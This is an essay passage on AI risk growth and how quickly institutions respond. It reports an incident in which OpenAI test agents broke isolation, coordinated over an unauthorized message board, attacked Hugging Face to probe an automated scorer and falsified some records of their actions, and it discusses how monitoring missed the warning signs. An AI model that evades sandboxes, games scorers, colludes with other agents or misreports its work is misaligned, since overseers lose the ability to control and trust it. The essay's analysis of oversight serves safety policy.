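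Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing attacks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations reported more than three times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

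According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months the following February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend. Anyone who had planned defenses around the November estimate had less time than they thought.

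### The attack on Hugging Face

Three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

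Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from July 7 to 13. They had to rely on AI to read much of the material, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Their account of the scale and motive is still the best independent evidence, but it can't establish what the agents did before or after that week.

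OpenAI's staff had seen signs much earlier. OpenAI dates the first unauthorized message to May 12, and one of its teams noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the system that the agents had used to communicate, which erased their message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had built another board.

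OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, 68 days after the first message. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. In Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, everyone could see the smoke, but at OpenAI different people saw different signs and nobody connected them in time.

Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and sometimes received rewards after doing so. In that case, the problem was growing while the company still treated its signs as separate technical issues.

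OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". How much time it leaves depends on what kind of disaster comes next. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a far shorter gap than the formula gives if minor incidents are a hundred times as common as catastrophes. With use doubling every seven months, the typical gap would be that short only if minor incidents were two or three times as common. But Amodei is worried about more capable agents, and the formula fails for them because the ratio changes.

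Cotra, one of the investigators, is also alarmed by the pace. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the attack with typical cases of reward hacking from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. She feels that the attack went more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, since nobody has a scale to measure that distance. She predicts more specifically that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

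Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, mostly small experiments. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden more if they had tried to fool human investigators.

### How people responded

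| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 7) | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs | same day |
| | President signs an order on access to new models | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI discloses its role in the attack (July 21) | Member of Congress calls for mandatory safety tests | within 2 days |
| | OpenAI announces new training safeguards | 4 weeks |
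| | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 5 weeks |
| | Amodei calls for slower AI development | 6 to 10 weeks |

Companies changed their conduct fastest. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its monitoring. Fortune reports that an automated alert should now reach staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and that staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI expects the new controls to add about 20% to the compute needed for parts of its training.

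Besides the attack, another reason for these changes was that OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its safety policy already committed it to pausing development at that level. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested a similar approach, arguing that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, so AI developers could agree in advance how to respond to a particular sign, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

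Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it later delayed its next model without a new incident prompting the delay. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. More companies may have been looking for such incidents by then, so the disclosures don't prove that the incidents had become more common.

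The legal response was quick but weak. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes an April meeting at which officials urged banks to protect their systems. An order on June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine advanced models before release. According to Mondaq, this was a notable change for an administration that had revoked the previous president's AI order on its first day. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says the June order's practical effect remained unclear.

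The National (2026) reports that after the attack, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The states' actions could establish what went wrong at OpenAI, but they didn't require other developers to test their models.

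Amodei changed his mind twice in 2026. He and Anthropic had mainly supported rules requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and serious incidents, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after the June order, he says that Mythos Preview and other recent evidence had made the risks undeniable. He wanted mandatory outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worried that policy was at least a year behind the technology. In September, after the attack, he also called for slower development.

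People can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about what to do. Amodei and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, both took the attack seriously, but Amodei wanted developers to slow down and Delangue wanted them to share more. Delangue said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret, and that every defender should have broad access to AI.

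## How long institutions have to react

Amodei's mandatory limits and Delangue's wider sharing would both take time to arrange, and AI would keep growing in the meantime. If a process takes D months and a quantity doubles every T months, then by the end of the process the quantity has grown by a factor of

2^(D/T).

Compute keeps growing exponentially while an institution notices a problem, decides what to do and puts the decision into effect. Halving the total time these steps take reduces the growth factor over that period to its square root. If compute would have grown 49-fold, it grows sevenfold instead.

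If compute doubles every T months, a legislature that needs D months to put a rule in force must start work when compute is at 2^(−D/T) of the level it will have reached when the rule takes effect. A delay of D months multiplies monthly use hazard by 2^(D/T), but it adds only D/T steps of step hazard if each doubling of compute brings one step.

### A week in March 2020

Researchers have studied the effects of such delays most closely in epidemics. England went into lockdown on March 23, 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2025 report on political decisions in the pandemic cites modelling that suggests a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by an estimated 48%, or about 23,000.

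Infections were doubling roughly every three to four days, so the formula predicts that a week's delay would quadruple deaths, and that locking down a week earlier would have cut them by 75%. The modelled effect is smaller, probably in part because many people had begun to stay home before the lockdown and growth was already slowing. For AI compute, two doublings take 14 to 18 months instead of a week.

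The comparison with the pandemic no longer holds once authorities act. A lockdown reduces infections, but a law requiring safety tests doesn't reduce the number of chips in data centers. Officials in 2020 could also count deaths every day, and they knew that keeping people apart would slow the disease. Governments have no such count for loss of control of AI, and no remedy they know will work.

### Legislative timetables

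The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. Its requirements apply in stages, and some of the most demanding cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies originally had to meet these requirements from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to the business federation FEDIL.

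| Process | Months | Growth if compute doubles every 7 months | Growth if compute doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment that postponed the duties, from proposal to force | 8 | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Postponement for stand-alone systems | 16 | 4.9-fold | 3.4-fold |
| AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 | 48-fold | 20-fold |
| AI Act, from proposal to duties for stand-alone systems | 79 | 2,500-fold | 440-fold |
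| AI Act, from proposal to duties for AI in products | 87 | 5,500-fold | 810-fold |

The seven-month doubling time goes back only to 2022, so the last three rows are rough.

The EU postponed these duties far faster than it created them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025, and the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. That was six days before the first duties would have applied. Legislators can evidently act quickly when a deadline is close, at least when the change gives companies more time.

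The high-risk duties are a poor test of how fast the EU can respond to frontier AI, though, because they mostly deal with discrimination, safety in ordinary use and other harms that don't require an especially powerful model. The rules for general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk, and they have applied since August 2025. Legislators added them to the 2021 proposal during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them a central issue.

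International talks on autonomous weapons have been even slower. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces them to 2013, when the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to hold a first meeting of experts. Thirteen years later, on November 21, 2026, they agreed to draw up a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. At fourfold growth a year, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, training compute for leading models would have grown about 67-million-fold in those years.

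The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blame military powers such as Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The experts also held only 30 days of formal meetings in the past three years, less than 3% of the time available, according to a United Nations transcript. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

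### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The US government showed in June 2026 that a state can act in hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this affected hundreds of millions of people.

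The government needed no new law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control statute and existing regulations, which let it tell a company by letter that certain exports need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such private letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. The department could also send the letter alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that license applications receive.

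It also helped that Anthropic runs these models on servers it controls, so it could switch them off everywhere at once. It couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so an order about foreigners affected everyone. The same letter would have done little about a model whose developer had already published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because people could keep running their own copies. The letter also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or developing better ones, so it left much of the state and step hazard inside the company unchanged.

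This speed left little time to check whether the order was justified. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Kessler said the department had assessed the risks itself. But the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

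The legal basis can also be challenged. Mayer Brown points out that the department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't one. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was motivated more by an existing feud with Anthropic than by a security concern. That suspicion is hard to dispel when the letter is private.

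The department exempted some trusted organizations from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Compute grew by only about 5% or 6% in those 18 days, so the review itself was very fast by the formula's standards.

The episode also changed how other companies behave. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the government's request, and opened it to the public 13 days later, on July 9. The June executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before release, and compute grows by about 10% in 30 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly completed it in August but declined to publish it. If the procedure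 were published, it could be just as quick, and companies would know what it required.

### Weak evidence early, strong evidence late

Even a government that can act quickly has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

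Exponential growth makes this dilemma worse. Suppose people learn about AI's harms in proportion to how much they use it, as Gans assumes. When a law takes 39 months to pass, its drafters start with only 2% to 5% of the experience that will exist when it takes effect. Waiting one more doubling would give them twice the evidence, but use would also be twice as high when the law took effect. Laboratory tests can supply some of the evidence sooner.

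Because of this dilemma, Anthropic first backed disclosure rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024, when AI-made biological weapons and loss of control were still future dangers, a detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Legislators could later use what developers disclosed to write narrower and stricter rules.

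He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company committed to a list of requirements for future models, he writes, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks were left off the list. Such a list would be harder to revise in a law than in a company's policy.

In June 2026 he proposed binding rules modeled on those for aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on these grounds and with protections against political favoritism.

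This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's problem if the second stage follows quickly. But Amodei also says that Congress can take several years to act, and he recommends the same patience about the next stage, when AI may need controls like those on nuclear materials. He wanted governments to prepare for such measures but not to "get ahead of ourselves" with them. By September he was asking for limits on the speed of development. If his view of what was necessary could change that much in about three months, rules that legislators start drafting only after a danger appears will probably come too late.

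### Testing after each rise in compute

Institutions can keep up by scheduling safety checks by growth in compute instead of by date. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts both hardware and better software. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every twofold rise. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that John Crox calculated, a fourfold rise takes seven months and a twofold rise takes three and a half. If effective compute took half as long to double, the tests would come twice as often.

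Both companies have since moved away from this. OpenAI's 2025 revision mainly ties testing to new models and to significant changes in how the company deploys them. Anthropic's 2026 revision relies on risk reports published every three to six months. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises about 3.3-fold in six months, so this schedule is currently a little stricter than the old fourfold rule. If progress accelerated, when frequent checks matter most, the schedule would become much looser.

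There were good reasons for the change. Effective compute is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how much extra compute a new algorithm is worth. Models can also improve without more training compute when they reason for longer or work in teams. A sensible schedule would test models after a set rise in compute or a set number of months, whichever came first, and add a test whenever a model did unexpectedly well.

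The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks. Officials can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. There must be many more now, but nobody has an exact count because developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute. At fivefold annual growth, the training compute of the largest models increases tenfold every 17 months, while the threshold stays the same.

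Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would keep the number of regulated companies small. But if software efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations can do what would have taken 27 times as much compute three years earlier. A higher threshold would therefore exempt models more dangerous than those the law originally covered. Regulators should use compute to choose which models to test, then base their next steps on the results.

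### Triggers and embedded evaluators

A government or company can also make an "if-then commitment", which is a decision in advance about what it will do if a test shows that an AI model has a particular ability. This shortens the delay to the time it takes to notice the ability and respond.

The trigger has to be set below the dangerous level, because capabilities keep growing during the response. For example, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities doubled every 4.7 months. If closing off access and fixing the most important software takes three months, capabilities grow 1.56-fold in that time, so the trigger should be set at about 64% of the dangerous level. Under the institute's earlier estimate of eight months, it could have been set at 77%.

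The June executive order contains part of such a system. It rules out mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Kessler's department can already restrict access by letter. A published benchmark and a legal power to act on it would come close to an if-then rule.

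Companies have adopted many such rules voluntarily. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* notes that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain. Their main weakness is that a company can change its commitments as the trigger approaches. In the 2026 revision of its framework, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell short, regardless of what its competitors did.

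Triggers also depend on someone noticing the danger in time. This is the main purpose of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to its employees'. They can follow a model during training and internal use, whereas an ordinary evaluator might see only a finished version shortly before release. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen separate signs of trouble for weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

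Anthropic adopted this part of Amodei's plan without waiting for other companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says Anthropic has given six METR staff members this kind of access, and compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

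The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the regulators they work for can order it to change its conduct. METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what they find. Six people also can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so they will have to rely on AI to pick out what matters. Even so, noticing a problem two months sooner saves as much time as passing a law two months faster, and it costs far less.

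### Why restraint becomes harder to verify

The time available to react can also shrink while countries are keeping an agreement with each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each worries that the other will secretly resume.

If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, it catches up after

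(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Copying slows down as the gap closes, so a follower that is six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's central case, compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute for its research and takes less time to catch up, even though the gap in capability is the same.

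The shorter this window is, the more inspection the countries need. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating when the rival doesn't respond. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race, so a country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, the chance that they catch it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w.

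| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Inspection rate needed per month | Value of the pause after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, the value of the pause falls below 1. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

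The agreement ends sooner if governments react slowly. If a government needs one month to restart development after it discovers cheating, the agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9, and a two-month delay cuts it to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree at all. They also never agree at the central inspection cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because it can then catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The five-year pause in *AI 2040* would therefore need much cheaper inspection or other terms that give both countries a reason to stay in the agreement. For example, Gan's agreement lasts 25.5 months if both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research.

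The dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose the values and inspection costs without evidence about what governments want. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In the central case, a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first after the pause ends. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat. A 32% chance of being caught in time can deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

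The window's shrinking requires only that compute grows during the pause and that the follower can use it for research. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later. The countries could tighten the inspection standard every few months or stop adding chips during the pause. A freeze on chips would keep the window at 12 months, but it would limit the compute available to customers and to the safety research that the pause is meant to make time for.
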